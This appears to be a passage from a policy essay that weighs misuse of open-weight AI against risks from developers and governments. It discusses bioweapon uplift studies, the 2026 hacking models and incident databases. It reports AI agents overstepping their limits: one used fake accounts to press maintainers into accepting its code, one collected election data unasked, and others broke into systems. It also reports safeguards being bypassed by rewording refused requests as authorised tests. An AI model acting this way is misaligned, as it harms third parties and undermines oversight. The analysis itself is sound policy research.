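Many people who worry about AI companies want governments to have more power over them, and they have a good argument. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Only a government can fine a developer or force it to hand over records or stop a launch. A supplier that could decide which lawful operations an army carried out would have the kind of private power over a state that Cotra warns about.

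The appeals court majority took this view in Anthropic's case, writing that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. The America First Policy Institute, which sides with the Pentagon, objected to the California ruling on similar grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

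Even an elected president must meet the conditions Congress set for using the military procurement law, including a written finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The Pentagon conceded in California that it had made procedural errors, and its records did not show which milder measures it had considered. An obvious one was to end the contract and buy from another supplier, which Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. Amodei had offered to help with the change.

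That choice would have been ordinary democratic control over a supplier. Telling every military contractor to shun the company was different, because it threatened any firm that might refuse the government in future. Governments act as a check on AI companies when they apply rules passed by a legislature, give their reasons publicly and have to defend them before independent judges. They become dangerous when a few officials can decide in secret, or punish anyone who refuses. The argument from elections does not apply in China, where citizens cannot vote their leaders out or rely on independent courts. In the United States it applies less to classified uses of AI, because voters cannot judge uses they don't know about.

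## Why might widespread misuse matter more?

Courts, inspectors and safety teams can act on a company or a ministry because it has a known location and few people in charge. They can do much less about thousands of unknown people running capable AI on their own computers. People who worry most about widespread misuse therefore think these users are the harder problem, even though each is far less powerful than a frontier developer.

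### A release cannot be undone

Developers cannot recall published weights or monitor private copies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that more people can get open-weight models than closed ones, that users can modify them more freely, and that these properties produce both the models' benefits and their risks.

The developer of a closed model can correct some of its mistakes after release. When Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude in September 2025, it banned their accounts. If the hackers had used a downloaded model, there would have been no accounts to ban, and perhaps nobody would have noticed them. If a developer learns a year after release that its open-weight model is far more dangerous than its tests suggested, it can stop distributing the model, but existing copies will still work and their owners can share them.

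Safeguards inside an open-weight model offer little protection against a determined user. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had altered to remove safeguards. Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive such changes, but Casper, a computer scientist who works on the problem, says the defences that developers add late in training still fail quickly. In a 2026 pilot described in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails left on modified open-weight models.

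Some of the resulting harm is already common. According to Casper, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has observed that offenders prefer open models for making sexual images of children, because the models work offline, where no service can detect the images. Casper thinks this is one of the first areas in which AI has done widespread and devastating harm. This abuse counts heavily in any tally of recorded harm, but hardly at all in a ranking by worst single event, because the victims are spread over many separate crimes.

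Because a developer cannot reverse a release, it depends heavily on the tests it runs beforehand. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that tests may be better at revealing dangers than at showing that a model is safe, since a test that finds nothing may have missed something. Developers also lack a common rule for acting on the results. *Beyond the Binary* found no widely adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model's weights.

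Irreversibility alone doesn't make a release dangerous, since published chemistry textbooks can't be withdrawn either. The case against open weights also depends on whether some people would use them to cause a disaster, and whether the models would help those people succeed.

### Many people with small chances

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument about such people in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make at home. Governments could not have stopped everyone from building one, and among billions of people a few would have wanted to. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. If a technology gave each of them the power to do so, disaster would be very likely however decent everyone else was.

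Suppose n actors each have an independent probability p of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that none of them causes one is (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1−(1−p)^n. For a thousand outsiders with a 0.1% chance each, that is 63%. For five developers with a 1% chance each, it is 4.9%, even though each developer is ten times as likely as any one outsider to cause a disaster.

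The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as some invented variations show.

| Invented case | Chance of at least one disaster in a year | Average number of disasters a year |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, each with a 1% chance | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 outsiders, each with a 0.1% chance | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 outsiders who each have a 1% chance in one year out of ten, and none in other years | 10% | 1 |
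| 1,000 outsiders, of whom only ten are willing and able, with a 0.1% chance each | 1.0% | 0.01 |

The table leaves out how bad each disaster is. In the second row, outsiders cause 20 times as many disasters as the developers, so the developers are still the greater danger if their average disaster is more than 20 times as bad. For example, if the average attack by outsiders killed 50 people, the developers would be the greater danger if their average disaster killed more than 1,000.

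Outsiders are also not independent, because many of them use the same few models. A new release can make all of them more capable at once, as in the third row, where the average number of disasters stays the same but they come about ten at a time, with quiet years in between. Ten attacks in one year could be worse than one a year for ten years, since hospitals and police would have to deal with them together. Attackers imitating one another would make the clustering stronger. Developers aren't independent either, since they copy one another's methods and race against the same rivals. A flaw in a shared training method could appear in all five companies' models.

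The bottom row matters most. Nearly everyone who downloads a model wants help with something ordinary, so the number of downloads is a poor guide to n. Terrorists could already do more damage than they do. A commenter on a LessWrong post about open-weight models recalled a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier asked for ideas for cheap, highly destructive attacks. Many of the entries needed no biological weapon, and hardly anyone has tried those attacks.

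A few people have been willing to kill on a large scale, though, and mainly lacked the skill. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people by releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. The paper argues that with AI a similar group could do far worse. But groups with Aum's money, members and aims have been very rare, so the example is evidence that few groups would try such an attack, though AI might considerably raise each one's chance of success.

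Bostrom's hypothesis also includes technologies that would tempt a few strong states to strike first, so it is not by itself a reason to worry more about outsiders than about powerful actors.

### Why biology is the hardest case

Because an infectious disease can spread from person to person, a weak group could use one to do far more harm than it could with a bomb. Defence is also slow, since a new vaccine takes months to develop, make and distribute, whereas a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days. The objection that outsiders cause only small disasters is therefore much weaker for biological attacks than for fraud or ordinary terrorism.

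*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, considers models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year, on average, than if only well-guarded closed models had the same ability. At 1 million to 10 million dollars per life, a range meant to allow for a pandemic's wider economic damage, the harm would be 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year.

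The average of 100,000 deaths a year comes mainly from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post says killed around 30 million people. In most years nobody would die. The post puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year, but 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the pandemics would have to be worse than COVID-19 on average. With 30,000 deaths, the yearly damage would still be enormous, at 30 billion to 300 billion dollars.

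The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, because it depends on how many bioterrorists are even slightly competent. One widely reported attack could also inspire others, much as mass shootings do. The estimate assumes that closed models have good safeguards, and releasing the weights adds less risk if people can get the same help from a closed model. The author also thinks that much stricter checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk at this level of AI ability, though not once AI can help design new biological weapons.

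Despite this estimate, the author thinks that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, mainly because it would help outside safety researchers and raise public awareness of what AI can do. The author would not campaign for release, because the deaths would be a serious harm and the benefit is uncertain. This judgement depends on a very pessimistic view of later AI. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, averaged over the possible outcomes.

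A fifth of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, as many as misuse would kill in 16,000 years at 100,000 deaths a year. So someone can accept one of the highest published figures for misuse and still think loss of control is far more dangerous. Neither number comes from measurement, and the takeover estimate extends beyond 2030. A reader who puts the chance of takeover by 2030 at a small fraction of 1% could reasonably rank biological misuse first.

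### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

Controlled studies can test whether AI makes an unskilled person more capable, which is one part of the estimate. Two studies from February 2026 had very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The effect is large, but the tasks involved no work with living cells.

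*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for the main steps of making a virus. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

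Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), though people with AI got further through most of the individual steps. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest handicap to a substantial benefit, but not with a fourfold benefit. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

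The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

Many people took the result to mean that the real obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill, sometimes called tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested this by examining participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did the analysis with the research organisation RAND.

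On one task, much of the AI group's failure happened before the bench work, and the models had often given wrong advice. The original records suggested that 56 people had made the right choices on paper and only 12 of them succeeded at the bench, a 21% success rate that points to poor hands-on skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone to the bench with a plan that could work, which makes the success rate 41%.

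According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This makes the trial less reassuring, but it does not show that a beginner with a 2026 model would succeed. Only a new trial with current models could settle that. The 41% is a best case, because the people who planned well may have been more skilful.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that security experts therefore rely too much on beginners' inexperience to prevent misuse. Their judgement deserves attention because they draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but trained scientists can forget how hard the basics once were. In the trial, most beginners struggled with tasks that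 experts had expected many more of them to finish.

The trial's age also makes it weaker evidence about current open-weight models. By the estimates given earlier, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to ten months, so in late 2026 anyone can probably download a model more capable than those the participants used in the summer of 2025.

### The first large attack

*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They said the group had begun using AI years earlier, in combat as well as in everyday work. This shows that at least one very violent organisation is willing to use AI, but not that AI has let it carry out a kind of attack it could not have managed before.

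*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a more sceptical assessment. It predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It lists propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. On this view, misuse would do a great deal of harm in total without any single catastrophe.

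In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, Casper, Juelich and their co-authors examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a catastrophic cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what would have caused it. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

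Casper explained part of the reasoning to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. Casper and the other authors count a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than 1 billion dollars in damage. Casper thinks two features of the first major attack involving AI are fairly easy to predict. It will probably be a type that companies and government institutes already test for, and it will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

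The second prediction is broad, but an attack could still contradict it if the attackers used a closed model with strong safeguards or stole one that its developer had never released. Either attack would weaken the belief that good safeguards on a closed model are enough more than it would weaken the case against open weights.

Even if both predictions come true, they will not show that outsiders are the largest danger. They cover only the first major terrorist attack, not whether an accident inside a company will come sooner or do more damage. A threshold of 50 casualties is also far below the losses feared by people who worry about the builders. And each of Casper's two likely sources involves a developer's decision, either to publish the weights or to sell access without adequate safeguards.

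### Compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues responded to warnings about open-weight models by arguing that researchers should measure a model's marginal risk, comparing it with closed models and older tools such as web search. Showing that an open model will answer a dangerous question proves little if a search engine gives the same answer.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of some attack is 1.0% with web search alone, 1.3% once closed chatbots exist, and 1.4% after a company publishes a model's weights. The release adds 0.1 percentage points. If better safeguards stopped the closed chatbots from helping, the chance before the release would be 1.0%, and the same release would add 0.4 points. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of releasing an open one.

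Safeguards on closed models still fail. Juelich reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, announced on 18 November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The plans included bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. For now, an open-weight model may therefore add less to this danger than people assume. But unlike the developers of open-weight models, the four companies can repair their safeguards and look for customers who have already asked for such plans.

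Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to say how large or small that risk was. They did think it was low in a few cases, including the automated search for software flaws, but the wave of vulnerabilities in 2026 has since been a much harder test of that judgement.

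The evidence has improved since 2024. The two biology studies compared people using AI with people using the internet without it, a comparison that earlier research often lacked. They found that AI gave a large benefit on computer-based tasks and a small, uncertain one in the laboratory. But neither study compared open models with closed ones, so they show what a person might gain from a model that does not refuse, but not how easily that person could get the same help elsewhere.

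The models have changed even more than the evidence. Llama 2, one of the open models Kapoor and colleagues gave as an example, was well behind the best closed models of its day. A finding that such a model added little to web search may not hold for an open model that trails the frontier by a few months. Their question is still the right one, but an answer from 2024 is out of date.

### Testing and filtering before release

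OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss model before publishing the weights in August 2025. According to *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, staff trained the model further, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They then compared the result with other models.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In both areas, o3 was itself below "High", the second-highest danger level in OpenAI's safety rules. The altered model may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance on them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

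The result is out of date because models far stronger than o3 are now free to download. The approach was sound because it tested what an attacker could turn the model into, not just how the model behaved as released. But comparing a new model with other open models is a weaker test when every developer relies on it. If ten releases in a row are each 10% more capable than the last, each adds little, yet the tenth is about 2.6 times as capable as the model before the first.

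Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper considers this the most promising defence for open weights. In an experiment he worked on with EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, filtering out information about biological hazards made a model roughly ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as earlier methods had. He calls it a proof of concept and warns that filtering huge amounts of data accurately is very hard. The LessWrong estimate includes a guess that such measures might only halve the risk from biological misuse or cut it to a third, because a determined group could teach the model the missing material.

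Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% as a result. The previous version had scored 33%.

The filter lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, while other improvements since the previous version had raised it by 57.5. Filtering may work less well for hacking than for biology. A model without facts about dangerous germs is still useful to most customers. But Moonshot's customers want a model that is good at programming, and learning how software works teaches much of what a hacker needs to know.

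Moonshot still gave up some ability to reduce misuse, which not every developer would do in a close race. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro have been public since 4 November, so if Moonshot later finds a better filter, it can use that filter only in future models.

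## What happened when open models became strong at hacking?

Events in 2026 partly tested the argument that misuse by outsiders matters most. In April, Anthropic had an AI model that could develop its own ways to break into well-protected software, and the company withheld it from the public. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that was nearly as capable. A wave of serious security problems followed in October, but the public evidence does not show that a downloaded model caused any of them.

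### A five-month head start

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, call it the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break in. Fasano and colleagues were writing for Anthropic, but an outside evaluation by AISI found Mythos exceptionally good at spotting security flaws, as Willison noted a week after the announcement. The results improved as AISI spent more on running the model, so an attacker with the weights but little money for computing would get less out of it.

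Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of putting the model on general sale. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in critical software. Anthropic expected other developers to build similarly capable models and wanted the defenders to start work before that happened.

Even when defenders find a flaw first, the fix they publish shows attackers where it was. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested how well Mythos Preview could turn such fixes into exploits. The model built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. It was also given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not available, and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Once attackers have a model like this, people who are slow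 to install updates are in much more danger.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

On 14 August the Chinese company Zhipu warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Zhipu made the model by training GLM-5.2 further. Zhipu released the weights around the end of August, a little under five months after the Mythos announcement.

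The closest comparison with Mythos comes from Anthropic. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

On two broader measures, GLM-5.3 was also near the best closed models of the spring. CAISI estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, and Barry estimated six to seven months.

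GLM-5.3 did less well at whole attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Astra is newer than Mythos Preview, so this does not contradict Anthropic's result. The tests suggest that GLM-5.3 was still unreliable at the steps before and after the exploit.

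In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes his early October judgement that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". The evidence supports this well for building exploits but less well for carrying out complete attacks.

The two models differed more in their safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past these protections between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but Irregular's tests also found weak safeguards, with GLM-5.3 refusing none of the attacks it was asked to carry out.

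Zhipu argued that small security teams and volunteer open-source maintainers should have strong defensive tools, not only the organisations that a closed developer selects. This has some support. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but a critic in the same article called this overstated.

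### Black October

In the second half of October, companies and agencies disclosed so many serious vulnerabilities and break-ins that people began to call the month "Black October". The best-known case was PHP2Shell, a pair of ten-year-old flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that researchers found the flaws with help from AI models. As of 21 October, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had seen no attacks using them. By 26 October it had confirmed some, and it gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix their systems.

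Lambert also mentions critical flaws in GitLab, a platform for storing and sharing code, and a suspected theft of billions in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. That strain could arise without any AI attacks, because responders have to deal with every newly published flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it.

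| Event | What the public evidence shows about AI |
|---|---|
| Discovery of the PHP flaws | Researchers used AI models; whether open-weight or closed is unclear |
| Attacks using the PHP flaws | No particular model shown |
| GitLab flaws | No particular model shown |
| Suspected theft at Binance | No particular model shown |
| Ransomware operation aimed at an estimated 62 organisations | Attackers used commercial models through an online service, which could be open-weight or closed |
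| An agent collects Georgia election data without being asked | A closed model, Claude |
| An agent in a British test tries to plant malicious code in a stranger's project | A closed model, Claude Mythos 5 |

The ransomware case shows criminals at work most clearly. Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes an operation by partners of two gangs, INC and The Gentlemen. A person wrote instructions for each victim and approved every step, and AI agents carried out the break-in. The records covered 133 sessions and 8,257 messages.

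When a model refused a request, the operator reworded it as an authorised security test instead of switching to another model. Criminals gain less from downloading an open model if they can get a hosted one to help, so this trick reduces the risk that open weights add.

The operation also depended heavily on old weaknesses. SOCRadar, a security company that investigated it, found that reused passwords helped the attackers most. In one case a single password opened a victim's remote-access system, servers and backups. Better passwords would have stopped some of the intrusions whatever model the attackers used. The attackers had mixed success against the security software that large companies use.

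The two Claude cases are small. In Georgia, an agent working on a statistics project took total vote counts from a public state website, and both Anthropic and the state say it never reached individual voters' records. In a British test in July, an agent that could not solve its task within the rules used fake accounts to press the people who ran an unrelated software project to accept its code. They refused, and AISI, which ran the test, reported no real-world harm. Like the intrusions by OpenAI's own agents, these cases count as failures of control. They provide no evidence about criminals using downloaded models, though headlines about "AI hacks" easily mix the two.

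Some people blamed open models anyway. In *Black October*, J_mili (2026) wrote on 22 October that hackers were using Chinese open models against Western institutions, and presumed that China had planned this all along. The post gives no evidence for either claim.

Criminals may still be misusing open-weight models despite the lack of proof. Nobody monitors private copies of GLM-5.3, so misuse of them is less likely to be discovered. SOCRadar learned as much as it did because the attackers left a folder of their files exposed on the internet. Public cases will therefore tend to involve closed models even if criminals use both kinds equally.

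The wave came about seven weeks after the release of the GLM-5.3 weights, which fits the misuse argument. But closed models had also improved since April, and defenders were using them to search old code, which could also explain the timing. Disclosure counts include flaws that defenders find and report as well as those that victims discover, so the rise shows that people found many more flaws, but not who found them or how much damage anyone did with them. Lake adds that some of the month's incidents came from human error.

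### From a flaw to a victim

In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used published security fixes to build web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including on a realistic test environment. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed.

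For the most recent versions of Firefox, the model needed a published fix and also a second, unpublished flaw that would get it past the browser's other protections. The researchers reported that flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

Lambert points out that a working exploit is only one step. The attacker still has to get people to visit the page before they update their browsers. To make money, the attacker must then find something valuable in the files and use it without getting caught.

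Cheaper exploits can still increase harm substantially. Anthropic's June study described building exploits as the step that has historically depended most on scarce experts. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack would bring in $20,000 and that all its other steps cost $5,000. If the exploit costs $100,000 in experts' time, nobody motivated by money will attempt the attack. If the exploit costs $1,000, the attack makes a $14,000 profit, and many smaller targets also become worth attacking.

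Defenders can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but that is still longer than the 12 hours GLM-5.3 took in its fastest successful attempt. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit while defence had not sped up. He thinks this could be temporary, because AI may eventually install fixes automatically. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

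### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Lambert had doubted the alarm from the start. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in April, he conceded that hacking was a more tangible danger than those people had earlier feared from open models. But he thought nobody could judge it without knowing what Mythos could do, how well the world's software would withstand attacks, and what it took to build and run a model of that size.

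On 6 October he went further, concluding that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the Mythos weights in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been available for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought a Mythos leak would have been bad for society and led to more security incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing problems rather than caused a sudden jump in risk.

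One weakness of this argument is that Glasswing's defenders had been searching critical software for almost five months before criminals could download GLM-5.3 in August. If the Mythos weights had leaked in April, attackers and defenders would have started together, and many of those 10,000 flaws would still have been unknown to the people who had to fix them. A mild autumn could therefore mean that the head start worked. How much it helped depends on how many flaws software makers had fixed, and users had patched, by late August, which the number of flaws found does not show.

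Lambert was also writing less than six weeks after the release. Criminals need time to build a new model into their methods, and victims often discover break-ins late. Even OpenAI's visit to the Medicare portal took about three months to become public.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe objects to the focus on a single threshold. In criminal hacking, some people break in, others sell access and others handle the money, and Saxe argues that no single task is the main bottleneck. A moderately capable model that criminals run privately could help with many of these tasks at once, for example by letting one person manage a team of hacking agents. If so, the important change may have come with GLM-5.2 in June, and it would appear as a gradual rise in ordinary crime rather than one dramatic attack. The ransomware operation partly fits this account, since its operators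 also used AI to keep track of victims and stolen passwords.

Two weeks after Lambert's post, Black October began. On 25 October he and Florian Brand asked on their podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, whether they had been wrong about open models and security. On 30 October Lambert largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it", and stressed that he was not a security expert.

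He took back the word "fine", or at least conceded that he should have defined it. He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had calmly predicted a period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder, which he had seen, and public infrastructure failing, which he had not.

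This is a smaller retreat than it may seem, because Lambert's original claim already allowed for a clear rise in incidents. That allowance also made the claim hard to disprove. Lambert had challenged his opponents to specify the harm they expected, but he did not say until 30 October how much harm would count against his own claim.

### How the predictions did

Lambert collected warnings from April to show that others had been alarmed. Other forecasts from the same month were more measured. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attackers to exploit known, unpatched flaws more often. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* compared Mythos to a better lock cutter for bicycle thieves in a city where many bicycles have no lock.

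| Forecast, April 2026 | What had happened by the end of October |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 April: such abilities will spread before long, and the fallout "could be severe" | They spread in under five months; whether the fallout was severe is disputed |
| Mowshowitz, 9 April: attackers would get new exploits for nearly all software, and "it would be chaos" | Critical flaws surged; Lambert saw chaos mainly among companies running large digital products |
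| Rob Wiblin, podcast host, 10 April: Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster" | No publicly known disaster traced to a model of this kind |
| Semafor, 15 April: the change may be less dramatic than some expect | Reused passwords still did much of the work in the ransomware case |
| Chmura, 28 April: more attacks on unpatched flaws, with a higher risk of large-scale disruption | Attackers exploited the PHP flaws within days; Lambert had not seen public infrastructure fail |

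Anthropic was right about the speed, which was the easiest part of its forecast to prove wrong, whereas its warning that the consequences "could be severe" was too weak to test. Wiblin made the boldest prediction and looks the most mistaken, but he was talking about criminals getting Mythos itself when defenders had barely started, and they didn't get it that early. Semafor and Chmura look the most accurate, partly because they predicted more of something that was already common.

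The year's evidence on hacking moderately supports the misuse argument. One company's restraint kept a dangerous ability scarce for less than six months, and criminals demonstrably use AI agents. But GLM-5.3 caused no known catastrophe in its first two months in public hands, and the suspicion that open weights made October worse is reasonable but unproven. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, may be stronger still, so it is too early to settle the question.

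### Why biology is a different test

Thousands of criminals try to hack something every day because it pays. If a new model helps them a lot, the effect should appear in victims' losses within months. Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that society can wait for this kind of harm to develop before reacting, because people would see it coming, though the damage might reach billions of dollars. He contrasts this with a superintelligent AI attempting a takeover, which would try to give no warning.

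A biological attack is closer to the second case, because very few people attempt one and the first success could do enormous harm. The high estimate of harm from open-weight models discussed earlier implies that they add about 0.33 percentage points to the annual chance of a pandemic. Even if that estimate is right, the chance of no such pandemic in any two months is more than 99.9%. September and October would therefore be almost equally likely to pass without one whether the danger is large or zero.

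A person who thinks Lambert was right about Mythos can still oppose releasing a model that is strong in biology. Nobody could stop a new disease as quickly as Mozilla repaired Firefox, and GLM-5.3's hacking scores don't measure how much it could help someone in a laboratory.

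## What do incident records and expert surveys show?

Incident records show far more harm caused by scammers and other users than by the companies that build frontier models. Experts asked about the years to 2030 rated the two kinds of danger about equally. Neither source shows that builders pose a greater risk than outsiders, but both have gaps large enough to hide a real difference.

### What the databases contain

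The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms drawn mostly from the news, logged 346 cases in 2025. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews found that 179 of them (52%) involved deepfakes (fake audio, video or images) and 132 (38%) involved fraud. Many involved both, because scammers use deepfakes to pose as relatives or celebrities.

The database's editors added another 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026) sorted them into ten groups in *AI Incident Roundup*. The last column below is a rough judgement based on the incidents' titles.

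| Group | Incidents | Who mostly acted |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | Outsiders |
| Political influence operations | 25 | Outsiders, some with links to states |
| Errors in court filings, reports and journalism | 19 | Careless users |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | Companies, mostly not frontier developers |
| Sexual images | 12 | Outsiders |
| Other fake media and privacy harms | 12 | Outsiders |
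| Chatbots linked to self-harm or violence | 11 | Users and developers' chatbots together |
| Agents and hacking | 11 | Mixed |
| Policing, war and other official decisions | 8 | Mostly governments |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Companies |

Outsiders were the main actors in four of the groups, which together account for 76 incidents, or 51%. Company-run systems also appear often, but at least half of the physical accidents involve robotaxis, which have little to do with the dispute about frontier models. Only a few incidents resemble the internal failures described earlier. In one, an AI agent inside Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it.

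MIT publishes a classification of the whole database, made with a language model. Malicious actors are the largest category, and most of those cases are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. About half of all incidents were intentional. Only 2% happened before deployment, when danger from builders should first appear.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that collects news reports automatically. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. One of the newest was a Dutch data company's lawsuit against OpenAI over training data. Another entry, the OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026), records a general warning from experts that scams would increase. The total therefore reflects news coverage more than harm. The monitor has recorded more incidents lately, but they make up a smaller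 share of all AI news than before.

### How much money scammers take

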